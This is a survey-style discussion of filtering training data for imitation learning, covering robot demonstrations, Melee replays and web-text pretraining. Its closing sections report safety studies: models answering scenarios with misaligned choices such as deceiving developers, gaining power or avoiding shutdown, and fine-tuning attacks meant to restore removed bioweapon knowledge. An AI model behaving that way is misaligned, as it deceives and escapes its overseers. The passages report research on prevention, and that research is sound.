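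These experiments were also certain to satisfy the method's main assumption, because Pan and colleagues made their logs by mixing the output of one good policy and one bad policy. Human amateurs, however, can be bad in many different ways. One yes-or-no answer is enough to rank two groups, but three groups have six possible orders, and telling those apart takes at least three answers in the worst case. The number grows quickly as more groups are added. Methods that start from a somewhat larger trusted set and weight each record by how closely it resembles that set don't need to sort people into groups.

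## Filtering demonstrations and game replays

Filters differ in how they decide which records are good enough to clone. A top-fraction filter ranks the records by some score and keeps, say, the best half. An outcome filter keeps the trajectories that ended well, such as won games. An actor filter keeps everything that certain people did, usually those with a high rank.

All of these change the clone in the same way. If a filter keeps a record of action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $P(\text{keep}\mid s,a)$, Bayes' rule gives the best clone of the retained records:

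$$\pi_{\text{keep}}(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{keep}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{keep}\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the mixture in the full log. An action becomes more common if the filter keeps it at a higher rate than the average action.

In the invented log, an outcome filter keeps 80% of steady choices, 40% of gambles and 56.8% of all episodes. Steady choices make up 42% of the full log and $0.42\times0.8/0.568=59\%$ of the retained episodes, and a clone trained on the retained episodes succeeds 63.7% of the time.

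| Episodes kept | Number | Steady | Clone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 42% | 56.8% |
| Successes | 568 | 59% | 63.7% |
| Skilled players | 200 | 90% | 76.0% |
| Skilled players' successes | 152 | 95% | 77.9% |

The outcome filter gains so little because 232 of the 568 successes followed a gamble that happened to work. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because every success has the same return. The top 10% of episodes by return would be 100 successes picked at random, and about 59% of them would be steady, the same share as among all successes.

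Outcome filters are weaker still in long games. In the invented log, the filter doubles the odds of steady against gamble because steady succeeds twice as often, but few single moves in a real game matter that much. Suppose a good move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52%, and people play it 40% of the time. Keeping only won games would raise the good move's share to just 40.9%. Most of the benefit of keeping won games must then come from roughly selecting for better players, who win more often.

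Selecting episodes by player skill works much better in the example. A clone trained on the 200 skilled episodes succeeds 76% of the time, but the analyst needs to know who the skilled players are, and the clone also copies their occasional gambles. Applying both filters removes some of these gambles and raises the success rate to 77.9%, but discards 85% of the log.

### Purity and coverage

The invented log has only one situation, so a strict filter reduces only its sample size. Real logs contain many situations, some of them rare. A filter that raises purity, the share of retained records that show good behavior, usually lowers coverage, which is how much of the range of situations and actions remains in the data.

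Filtering can remove every example of a rare situation. If a situation arises in 1% of demonstrations, the probability that a set of 300 contains no example of it is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. If a filter keeps a random quarter of that set, the probability rises to $0.99^{75}$, or about 47%. A quality filter can do worse than a random one, because some useful situations occur mainly in poor demonstrations. Careful operators rarely drop the nut, so most examples of picking it up again come from clumsy operators. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* gives such recoveries as a reason to keep some non-expert demonstrations.

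A test of a filter should therefore compare training on the filtered data with training on a random subset of the same size and with training on all the data. The random subset is no purer than the full data, so if the filtered data gives better results, the filter selects better records than chance would. Discarding the other records is justified only if the filtered data also gives better results than the full data.

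### A controlled test on Square

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, made both comparisons on robomimic, the collection of robot demonstrations from operators of known skill. Each task had 300 demonstrations, which for the main tasks came from six operators at three skill levels. Every demonstration succeeded, so an outcome filter would have kept them all. They used various scores to select 25%, 50% or 75% of the demonstrations, and within each task they trained every policy of a given type for the same number of steps. Most were diffusion policies, which produce a movement by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The main experiments took 267 training runs and 44,100 test episodes.

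*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* proposed one of the scores as a measure of smoothness. The idea is that shaky movements add high-frequency components to the path of the robot's gripper. The score adds up the power at all frequencies, and the filter keeps the demonstrations with the lowest totals.

Adding up all the frequencies defeats the purpose. Let $x(t)$ be the gripper's position at each of $T$ time steps and $X(k)$ its discrete Fourier transform, which splits the path into frequencies $k$. Parseval's identity states that

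$$\sum_k \lVert X(k)\rVert^2 = T\sum_{t}\lVert x(t)\rVert^2 = T^2\,\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

The left side is the score, and the right side depends only on the number of time steps and the gripper's average squared distance from the coordinate origin. Shuffling the time steps would make the gripper jump around but would not change the score.

The gripper works in much the same area in every demonstration of a task, so that average varied by only 3 to 5%, and the score was nearly proportional to $T^2$. On Square, the task of fitting a nut onto a rod, the score's rank correlation with episode length was 0.999, and the lowest-scoring half of the data was exactly the shortest half.

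Short demonstrations made better training data than randomly chosen ones. The table gives success rates on Square for some of the selections. The CUPID method (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates each demonstration's effect on the policy's success. "Most varied paths" scores demonstrations by how much variety they add to the set.

| Selection | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
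| Random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Lowest jerk | not tested | 77.6% | 79.0% |
| CUPID | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Most varied paths | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%. After correction for the number of comparisons, three selections on Square significantly beat random ones: the shortest half, the half with the lowest jerk, and the 75% with the least total power in the gripper's velocity. No selection significantly beat training on all the data, either on Square or on the easier Can task. The velocity selection reached 82.4%, and the 95% interval for its difference from full data runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 6.4, so a modest benefit is still possible.

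The results at 25% show that purer data can help very little. Of the 75 shortest demonstrations, 60 came from the most skilled operators and three from the least skilled, whereas a random selection would contain about 25 of each. Yet the policies trained on the two selections performed almost equally, at 63.0% and 62.5%. Lost coverage may have canceled the gain in purity. Xu and colleagues also matched the number of demonstrations rather than the number of time steps, so the short demonstrations provided about 40% fewer time steps than average ones would.

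Selecting demonstrations for variety, a way to increase coverage, hurt performance the most. On Square, the 75 demonstrations that added the most variety included 51 from the least skilled operators and only two from the most skilled, probably because fumbling produces unusual paths. Policies trained on these 75 succeeded 41.7% of the time, while those trained on three separate random selections averaged between 59.8% and 62.5%. On Can, success fell from 94.7% with random selection to 74.0%.

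The mix of operators can't be the whole explanation. Two selections based on another diversity measure contained the same number of demonstrations from each skill level, but the policies trained on them succeeded 47% and 58% of the time. Xu and colleagues also adapted these measures from published methods and left out some of the original steps, so the results don't show that the original methods work poorly.

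Their most uncomfortable finding is that the benefit of filtering depended on how they tested the policies. At first they tested several saved versions of each policy on 50 episodes and reported the best result. By that measure, keeping the shortest 75% seemed to raise success on Square from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final version from the same training runs, on 200 episodes, success was 80.5% with all the data and 79.5% with the selection. The advantage also reversed for a clone with memory.

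With 50 episodes and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is almost 6 points, so the best of several results is likely to be too high. This bias can't explain every difference, because the full-data diffusion policies scored higher under the new procedure. Xu and colleagues also changed the random seed for the tests and did not separate the effects.

### Where filtering has helped

Agia and colleagues found much larger benefits with CUPID. They begin by training a policy on all the demonstrations and letting it attempt the task 25 to 100 times. Each success counts as a return of $+1$ and each failure as $-1$. They then ask how the policy's expected return $J$ would change if a given demonstration $\xi$ counted slightly more in training. If $\varepsilon$ is the extra weight on that demonstration's loss $\ell$, the answer is

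$$\left.\frac{dJ}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\nabla_\theta J^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\xi)$$

The vector $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(\xi)$ describes how the policy's parameters $\theta$ would shift if the demonstration $\xi$ were given slightly more weight in training, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying this vector by $\nabla_\theta J$, the gradient of the expected return, converts the shift into a change in return. Nobody can calculate $\nabla_\theta J$ exactly, so CUPID estimates it from the recorded attempts. A demonstration gains credit if it makes the actions in successful attempts more probable, and loses credit if it does the same for failed attempts. CUPID then removes the demonstrations with the least credit.

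CUPID relies on the assumption that its tests resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. The tests provide information that no score computed from the log alone can contain. In one experiment, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations slid the bin into place, and 40 picked it up and moved it first. The experimenters then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. A policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin, and it failed every time. Policies trained on the data CUPID selected succeeded in 84 to 88% of attempts. Two filters that used quality scores wrongly rated the pick-and-place movements as poor because they were more variable, and policies trained on the data these filters selected kept sliding the bin.

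On Square, however, Agia and colleagues agree with CuraEval. Removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Even a filter that used the true skill labels lowered success on two of their three robomimic tasks, Square and lifting a cube. The lifting task was so easy that 15% of the data was enough. Filtering helped on the third task, which requires two arms to work together precisely.

The spectral score has a similar record. Its inventors reported 90% success on robomimic's Square data with half the demonstrations and 87% with all of them, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. On demonstrations from 15 people without robotics experience, keeping half the data raised success from 44% to 79% on Square and from 31% to 86% on Can. The inventors did not train policies on random halves for comparison, but discarding data at random seems very unlikely to have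 produced gains that large.

The score cannot have detected shaky movements as such, since Parseval's identity holds for any path. It probably removed the longest demonstrations, which in this collection would tend to involve the most trial and error. The same approach helped when five older adults each recorded 15 to 20 demonstrations of opening a microwave. The experimenters fine-tuned a separate copy of a general-purpose robot model on each person's demonstrations. Discarding 40% of the demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%. All five models improved, by 5 to 40 percentage points, though each success rate comes from only 20 attempts.

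In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found some of the largest gains from filtering when the demonstrations came from a different setting. They trained real robots on ten real demonstrations per task plus up to 1,200 simulated ones. With all the simulated demonstrations included, the robots succeeded in 25.8% of attempts, averaged over three tasks. A random half did equally well. Success rose to 73.3% with half selected by CUPID, and to 85.8% with half selected by their own method, TUCO.

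TUCO uses CUPID's estimates but also tries to preserve coverage by favoring demonstrations that affect the recorded attempts differently from those already chosen. This seems a better measure of coverage than how varied the paths are, because an unusual path gets no credit unless it helps the robot succeed.

Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in their data. Filtering helps a lot when some of the records would teach the policy to fail, as with simulated demonstrations that don't transfer or a strategy that no longer works. It has much less to fix in Robomimic's Square demonstrations, because they all succeed and Guo and colleagues found that policies trained on the less skilled operators' data were mainly slow. Some of the advantage of short demonstrations over random ones may be speed, since Xu and colleagues counted attempts longer than 500 steps as failures.

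Results conflict even on Square, where Zhu and colleagues report that policies trained on half the demonstrations, selected by TUCO, did better than policies trained on the full set. They started with fewer demonstrations (192) and averaged over the last ten saved versions of each policy. Nobody has yet tested TUCO under CuraEval's procedure.

### Finding bad demonstrations without improving the policy

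Researchers often judge a score by how well it detects bad demonstrations. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested whether good detection leads to good policies. Bedi took clean demonstrations of a simulated arm carrying an object to a goal, damaged 40% of them, and ranked them all with seven scores that did not use the labels marking which were damaged. For each score, Bedi trained a clone on 150 of the demonstrations it kept, so every clone had the same amount of data.

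A general outlier detector easily found the subtle damage, such as shaky movements or an episode cut short. Given a random pair of one clean and one damaged demonstration, it ranked the clean one higher 97% of the time. Filtering with it raised the clone's success rate from 55% to 71%, close to the 72% that a perfect filter achieved. But a score that rewards varied actions ranked the damaged demonstrations higher almost every time, because shaking makes actions more varied.

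In another version of the test, the damaged demonstrations opened the gripper too early and dropped the object. The outlier detector, which used only actions, did little better than chance. A smoothness score rated the damaged demonstration higher about three-quarters of the time. Two scores that also used the state of the arm and the object ranked 86% and 76% of pairs correctly. Filtering with the first raised success from 36% to 48%, while filtering with the second raised it only to 37%. A perfect filter raised it to 63%.

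Bedi's explanation is that behavior cloning averages over demonstrations, so random shaking largely cancels out, but dropping the object in the same place each time does not. A majority vote fails to correct shared mistakes for the same reason. The scores that ignored the state of the world were worst at detecting the most harmful mistakes. However, Bedi chose the two kinds of damage to bring out this contrast and used only three training runs per condition, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

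The ranking of the scores is uncertain too. In a follow-up by Bedi, *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), the score that had barely helped against dropped objects was close to a perfect filter. The score that had helped most against dropped objects varied so much between runs that a single run might give no improvement. Bedi also warns that bad episodes often differ in length from good ones, so a score can appear to detect quality when it mostly measures length. He recommends cutting all demonstrations to the length of the shortest successful one before scoring them.

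*Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) tested smoothness, jerk and path length scores on another robomimic collection, with ten training runs per condition. It concludes that the data demonstrably contained useful information, but none of the scores recovered it. A score's accuracy at detecting bad demonstrations was at best a rough guide to how useful it was for filtering.

### From all players to winning experts

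Game replays usually carry better signals of quality than robot demonstrations because they record who won and often each player's rank. Janati and colleagues used both wins and ranks to train Faynt, a family of models for *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. Their log of about 840,000 ranked matches covers the Platinum, Diamond and Master tiers, of which Master is the highest. Each match provides one trajectory per player, so filtering for winners keeps one trajectory from nearly every match.

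Winning alone is a noisy signal. Master players won only 61% of their 140,043 matches against Diamond players, so a winner filter keeps the lower-ranked player's side in the other 39%. Filtering by rank alone keeps games in which a strong player performed badly.

Janati and colleagues first trained two models, with 10 million and 75 million parameters, on all the play in the log. They then continued training in four stages:

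1. both sides of every match;
2. the winner's side only;
3. winners ranked Diamond or Master;
4. winners ranked Master, for half of the training in this round.

The number of eligible matches fell from 823,083 to 256,532 over these stages. Training on all the eligible matches first should reduce the loss of coverage, because the model has already learned how to respond in situations that expert winners rarely reach. AlphaStar, a program that plays *StarCraft II*, had also been fine-tuned on winning replays by higher-rated players in 2019.

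During the last stage, the models got better at predicting the play of winning Masters but worse at predicting that of winning Diamond players and the log as a whole. Janati and colleagues therefore used a mixture of about 90% Master winners and 10% Diamond winners for the next round.

They also needed a way to decide which saved version of a model to keep. The ordinary prediction loss rewards a model for predicting losers and weaker players too. They replaced it with

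$$W=0.9\,L_{\text{Master, won}}+0.1\,L_{\text{Diamond, won}}$$

where each $L$ is the average prediction loss on held-out play by winners of that rank. The table compares both measures with the share of games each model won in a series of 152 against other programs.

| Model | Overall loss | $W$ | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M, all play | 0.797 | 0.812 | 32.2% |
| 75M, all play | 0.765 | 0.775 | 45.4% |
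| 10M, after further training | 0.769 | 0.757 | 69.7% |
| 75M, after further training | 0.741 | 0.725 | 80.9% |

$W$ ranks the four models correctly, but the overall loss swaps the middle two. The comparison covers only four models, and Janati and colleagues had already used $W$ to choose the two later ones. Still, it suggests that the validation data should be filtered for good play, as well as the training data.

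Training on winners also improved the models' play from behind. Winners sometimes lose the first life, so their games include examples of comebacks. The smaller model's win rate after losing the first life rose from 7% to 41%, and the larger model's from 29% to 53%.

The experiment doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the models also trained for longer and at a lower learning rate. The stage before the first filter, which used both sides of every match, produced about 90% of that round's improvement in overall loss and about half of the improvement in $W$. The rest came as the filters tightened and the learning rate fell. Janati and colleagues did not train a comparison model for equally long on unfiltered play, and they ran each configuration only once.

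After the filtered rounds, the small model was trained to match the larger model's probabilities as well as the recorded actions, a technique called distillation. Its win over the larger model's earlier version, despite its smaller size, therefore reflects distillation and extra training as well as filtering. The larger model's rise from 45.4% to 80.9% is clearer evidence for filtering, because its size stayed the same and it was not trained to match another model. But nobody knows how much it would have improved with the same amount of extra training on data from all players.

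Filtered imitation also left much room for improvement. The small model won 23 of 68 games, and the large one 25, against Slippi-AI, another program, in a strong version with no added reaction delay. Janati and colleagues then trained both models further with reinforcement learning, mostly by having them play against themselves. After this training, the small model won all 68 games in the same test, and the large one won 58.

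## Filtering text for language models

Web text is a behavior log in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word the writer chose. People wrote it to argue, sell things or ask for help. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, clones the behavior in this log by training the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one), regardless of who wrote it. The usual source is Common Crawl, an archive of the public web. One version, with pages from before 2023, contains 240 trillion tokens.

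A web page has no winner and rarely a rating, so a filter needs some other sign of quality. Simple rules can remove spam and broken pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests several, including one that discards pages with too much repetition and another that discards pages with almost no common English words such as "the" or "with". These rules can't separate good explanations from bad ones, so many developers add classifier-based quality filtering, which compares each document with a small set of documents they trust.

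### How a classifier scores a document

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the method in four steps:

1. Choose a reference set of documents that someone considers good. Developers have used Wikipedia, books, and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.
2. Convert every document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar documents get similar numbers.
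3. Train a binary classifier on equal numbers of reference and crawl documents to predict which of the two collections a document came from. Its output is a score between 0 and 1.
4. Score the crawl and keep the top fraction, such as the best 10%.

The first step relies on the anchor assumption, because someone has to decide that the reference set is good. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on a large language model's judgment of quality. Judging billions of documents would take too much computation, so the method groups similar documents, has the language model grade a sample from each group, and splits any group with mixed grades. The paper also sets two goals for a filter: the documents it keeps should be much better on average than the whole crawl, and those it discards should be much worse. The second goal rules out a filter that keeps one excellent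 document and discards everything else.

The classifier's score has a simple interpretation. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{crawl}}(x)$ be the probabilities of drawing document $x$ from the reference set and from the crawl. Since the classifier trains on equal numbers from each, Bayes' rule gives the best possible score:

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

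The score rises with $r$, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by this likelihood ratio. To rank high, a document must be much more typical of the reference set than of the crawl, not just common in the reference set.

This example uses two documents, a product question with its answer and a worked physics solution, and assumes the classifier can only recognize each document's type. The shares below are invented.

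| Kind of document | Share of reference set | Share of crawl | Ratio $r$ | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product question | 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Physics solution | 0.2% | 0.01% | 20 | 0.95 |

The classifier ranks the physics solution above the product question. Ranking the documents only by how typical they are of the reference set would reverse that order, because product questions are five times as common there. If the filter keeps 1% of the crawl and its cutoff falls between the two scores, it removes all product questions, and physics solutions make up 1% of the retained text, five times their share of the reference set.

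### Filtered text can beat its own reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text from a large web crawl, filtered more and more strictly. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of grade-school science. But when the filter used mathematical web pages as its reference set, accuracy fell at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected text was too specialized.

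Many of the same models got worse at predicting the reference set. With four of the five reference sets, the loss first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of those four, strict filtering gave a higher loss than no filtering. The loss kept falling only with the fifth set, which was made of ARC-Easy's own questions.

If a model fits its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference set is

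$$H(p_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_{\text{keep}})$$

This loss splits into entropy and divergence, as the cloning loss does, and filtering changes only the divergence. On this reading, a rising loss means strict filtering moved the retained text away from the documents it was supposed to resemble.

Nait Saada and colleagues split one reference set into ten parts by classifier score to find out where the loss came from. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. In effect, the classifier had filtered the reference set as well as the crawl. Low-scoring reference documents look like ordinary web pages, which the filter removes, just as it removed the product questions. The high-scoring part was also closer in content to the science test.

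The invented log of steady choices and gambles shows how this can help. Suppose the reference set is a small sample of skilled play, which is 90% steady, and the full log replaces the crawl. The ratio is $0.9/0.42=2.1$ for steady choices and $0.1/0.58=0.17$ for gambles. A cutoff at 1 keeps all 420 steady choices, including the 240 by unskilled players, and discards every gamble. A clone of the retained choices succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 76% for a clone of the reference set. But its loss on the reference set is infinite, because it gives zero probability to gambles, which make up a tenth of the set.

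The cutoff exaggerates whatever distinguishes the reference set from the crawl, good or bad. If the reference set were a sample of unskilled play, the ratios would be 0.71 for steady and 1.21 for gamble. The same filter would keep only gambles, and the clone would succeed 40% of the time.

Nait Saada and colleagues also report a case in which filtered web text beat its reference set. They filtered a crawl, kept the top 20% as a new, very large reference set, and then used that set to filter the crawl again, keeping the top 1%. A model trained on the top 1% scored 53.8%, while one trained on the new reference set scored 50.1%. Their conclusion that filtering can be better than collecting more high-quality data seems too strong, because the reference set was itself a fifth of a web crawl. The result shows that a strict filter beat a loose one, and an equally large collection of carefully edited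 text might have done better than either.

They also doubt that the classifier measures general quality. They argue that clean text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should predict dirty text at least as well as a model trained on the dirty text does. This was mostly true when "dirty" meant that more of the documents had their words scrambled, but not generally true when the classifier's scores defined which text was cleaner. The scores seem closer to a measure of style or subject.

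### How strict a filter should be

Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, choose the subject matter explicitly by selecting documents that resemble the practice questions of chosen tests. When they targeted HellaSwag, which asks how everyday scenes continue, the model scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so the documents selected for HellaSwag were of almost no help there. When they targeted MMLU instead, the model scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag.

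Selecting text for ten standard tests together avoided most of these losses on those ten. But the resulting model came third on 39 other tests, behind a model trained on text selected for those 39 and one trained on text chosen by an ordinary quality classifier. The three selection methods agreed on only 19% of the documents each placed in its top tenth. There is therefore no single correct ranking of documents for a filter to learn, even if everyone agrees about values.

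The best strictness also depends on how much computation goes into training. Mizrahi and colleagues compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a crawl that had already been through some cleaning. The best choice was 3% for training runs of $10^{20}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), about 10% at $10^{22}$, and 30% at $10^{23}$. They summarize the trend with

$$F_{\text{opt}}(C)=4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

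where $C$ is the number of operations and $F_{\text{opt}}$ is the percentage of text to keep. Under this formula, 16 times as much computation doubles the share worth keeping. Small models seem to need selective data, whereas larger models can learn from text that is noisier but more varied. The trend was much weaker when the size of the model stayed fixed and only the amount of training text grew.

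Strict filters also leave too little text for large training runs. The top 10% of that crawl is 630 billion tokens, while developers typically train production models on more than 15 trillion. A developer with enough computation to train on more than the filtered text must either repeat it or add worse text.

Mohri and colleagues studied this choice by training models of many sizes on small random samples of Common Crawl, repeating the text as often as was useful. They made five filtered versions of a sample of about 670 million tokens, keeping between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text, and measured the models' loss on three other collections of web and educational text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when training used little computation, but it beat all five filtered versions when the models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training.

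Larger samples needed more repetition before the unfiltered text gave better results. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens would give better results than RefinedWeb, one of the five filters, at around $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 2,000 times the $5\times10^{26}$ they give for the largest pretraining runs. The formula from Mizrahi and colleagues would keep 100% of the text at about $4\times10^{25}$ operations, but it describes a crawl that was already fairly clean, and they warn that it may fail at extreme scales. Both studies suggest that filters should get looser as computation grows, but neither establishes when to stop filtering.

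Even obvious junk did little harm to large models. Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words shuffled into random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters did better with most of these additions than without them, probably because shuffled documents still show which words tend to occur together.

Junk text can be harmless because a behavior clone averages the habits in its training data separately for each situation. A few words are usually enough to show that a document is scrambled, so the model can learn to produce scrambled text only when the preceding text is scrambled. This fails at the first word of a document, which has nothing before it to identify the source, and the models trained with shuffled documents lost their advantage there.

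False statements are more dangerous than noise because they appear in the same situations as true ones. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that. Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for documents relevant to exam questions in four subjects and found that documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. This is reassuring about settled facts, but it is little evidence about conduct, where bad examples may be common.

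### Toxic text can make a model easier to correct

Developers often remove toxic text from training data because a model trained to imitate abusive writers will sometimes be abusive. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing it is still right if the model goes through further training or control before anyone uses it. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts.

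They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, starting with a prompt asking for respectful language. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favor the better of two answers. Another method, steering, finds directions in the model's internal activations that distinguish toxic text from harmless text and pushes the activations away from the toxic side while the model writes. The table shows the average toxicity score, from 0 to 100, that an automatic tool gave the models' responses to one set of prompts.

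| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but it made every treatment work better. The advantage was small for prompting and fine-tuning, and large for DPO and steering. Greater damage to the model does not fully explain the advantage, because weak steering left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the clean model, and with a lower loss on ordinary web text (2.65 against 2.88). Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity to 2.6 but raised its loss to 3.23.

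Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in directions it also uses for unrelated things, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those things too. More examples would give toxicity a more distinct direction. As evidence, simple classifiers detected toxic text from internal activations slightly more accurately in a model trained with 4chan posts than in one trained without them.

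With steering, the benefit peaked when around 10% of the text came from 4chan, and then shrank. Li and colleagues recommend finding the right amount by experiment, and there is no reason to expect 10% to be right for other models. They also kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models given 4chan posts trained on more text. That could explain some improvement in general ability, but it seems unlikely to explain such large differences in how well steering worked.

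### Adding examples of good conduct

An AI assistant will meet situations that are rare in ordinary web text, such as a chance to avoid being shut down. Much of what people have written about AI in those situations is fiction or warnings. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such writing affects how models behave.

The researchers trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first used ordinary text. For the second, they removed the roughly 9% of pretraining documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human characters. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added artificial news stories, research papers, science fiction and other documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. The AI in these documents behaved well at moments of high risk for one model and badly for the other.

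The experimenters then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two sets of questions. Each question offered two possible actions, and the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or gaining power, would serve an AI with goals of its own. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in the first set but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, scenarios covered | Misaligned answers, scenarios held out |
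|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced misaligned answers far more than removing discussion of AI did. The held-out result is stronger evidence than the fall from 45% to 9%, which was measured on scenarios that were each described in thousands of the added documents. But one language model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so the held-out questions may not have been very different from the others.

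Random answers to a question with two options would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the baseline score of 45% may reflect near-indifference more than an inclination to misbehave. For the same reason, the 51% after adding bad examples does not show a strong preference for bad actions. The experiment does show that adding good examples gave the model a strong preference for the good option when answering these questions. It did not test what the model would do during a long task with real tools.

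The effect persisted after all four models went through the same fine-tuning and DPO to become helpful assistants. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs gave 9% misaligned answers on the covered scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one, which fits the finding that training on toxic text can make later correction easier.

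Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering did less because it kept the model from learning about these situations. Their good examples often show an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it, so the model learns about the temptation and the response together. But adding the documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the additions began.

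### When to introduce the safety data

Developers can add such documents late in training. In one version of the experiment, Tice and colleagues used them only in a final stage that made up about 1% of training. This model was trained on only about a tenth as many artificial tokens as the model given good examples throughout. After the later fine-tuning and DPO, 15.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 13.2% for the other model. Developers could therefore apply the method to a model they have already pretrained.

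Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the starting point more systematically. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They began with safe text only, then added material made from harmful web pages after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or not at all. They rewrote some pages to explain the danger, turned the worst into requests followed by refusals, and in some runs marked harmful text with a tag.

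Immediately after pretraining, with ordinary sampling, the models that began at 20% or 60% were the least likely to continue a harmful request, and the model that saw only safe text was the most likely. Starting after 20% also gave the best protection when the experimenters later fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems. Such fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

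The best starting time changed to 0% when Sam and colleagues used the tag to control the output, probably because an earlier start gave the model more time to learn what the tag meant. In this method, the model drafts several continuations at once, and the software drops those to which the model assigns a high probability of the harmful tag. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't completely separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone can't explain why starting at 20% or 60% sometimes worked better than starting at 0%.

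### When removal works better

The case for removal is strongest when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of technical keywords, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A looser version used a classifier in the last stage of training to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

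The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about dangerous biology, they did no better than chance when they had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. They also resisted attempts to teach them the material, through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much. Such an attack takes little computation, but O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text on a dangerous subject may be hard to obtain.

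Removing a subject from the training data may work better in larger training runs, whereas the case for filtering by quality gets weaker. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that, as computation increases, loss on the removed subject falls more slowly for models trained on filtered data. As training runs grow, an unfiltered model therefore needs a smaller fraction of a filtered model's computation to match it on that subject.

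Removing text failed when the attacker put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, because the filtered models could read it and respond about as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with deliberate errors about dangerous biology, but these often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject.

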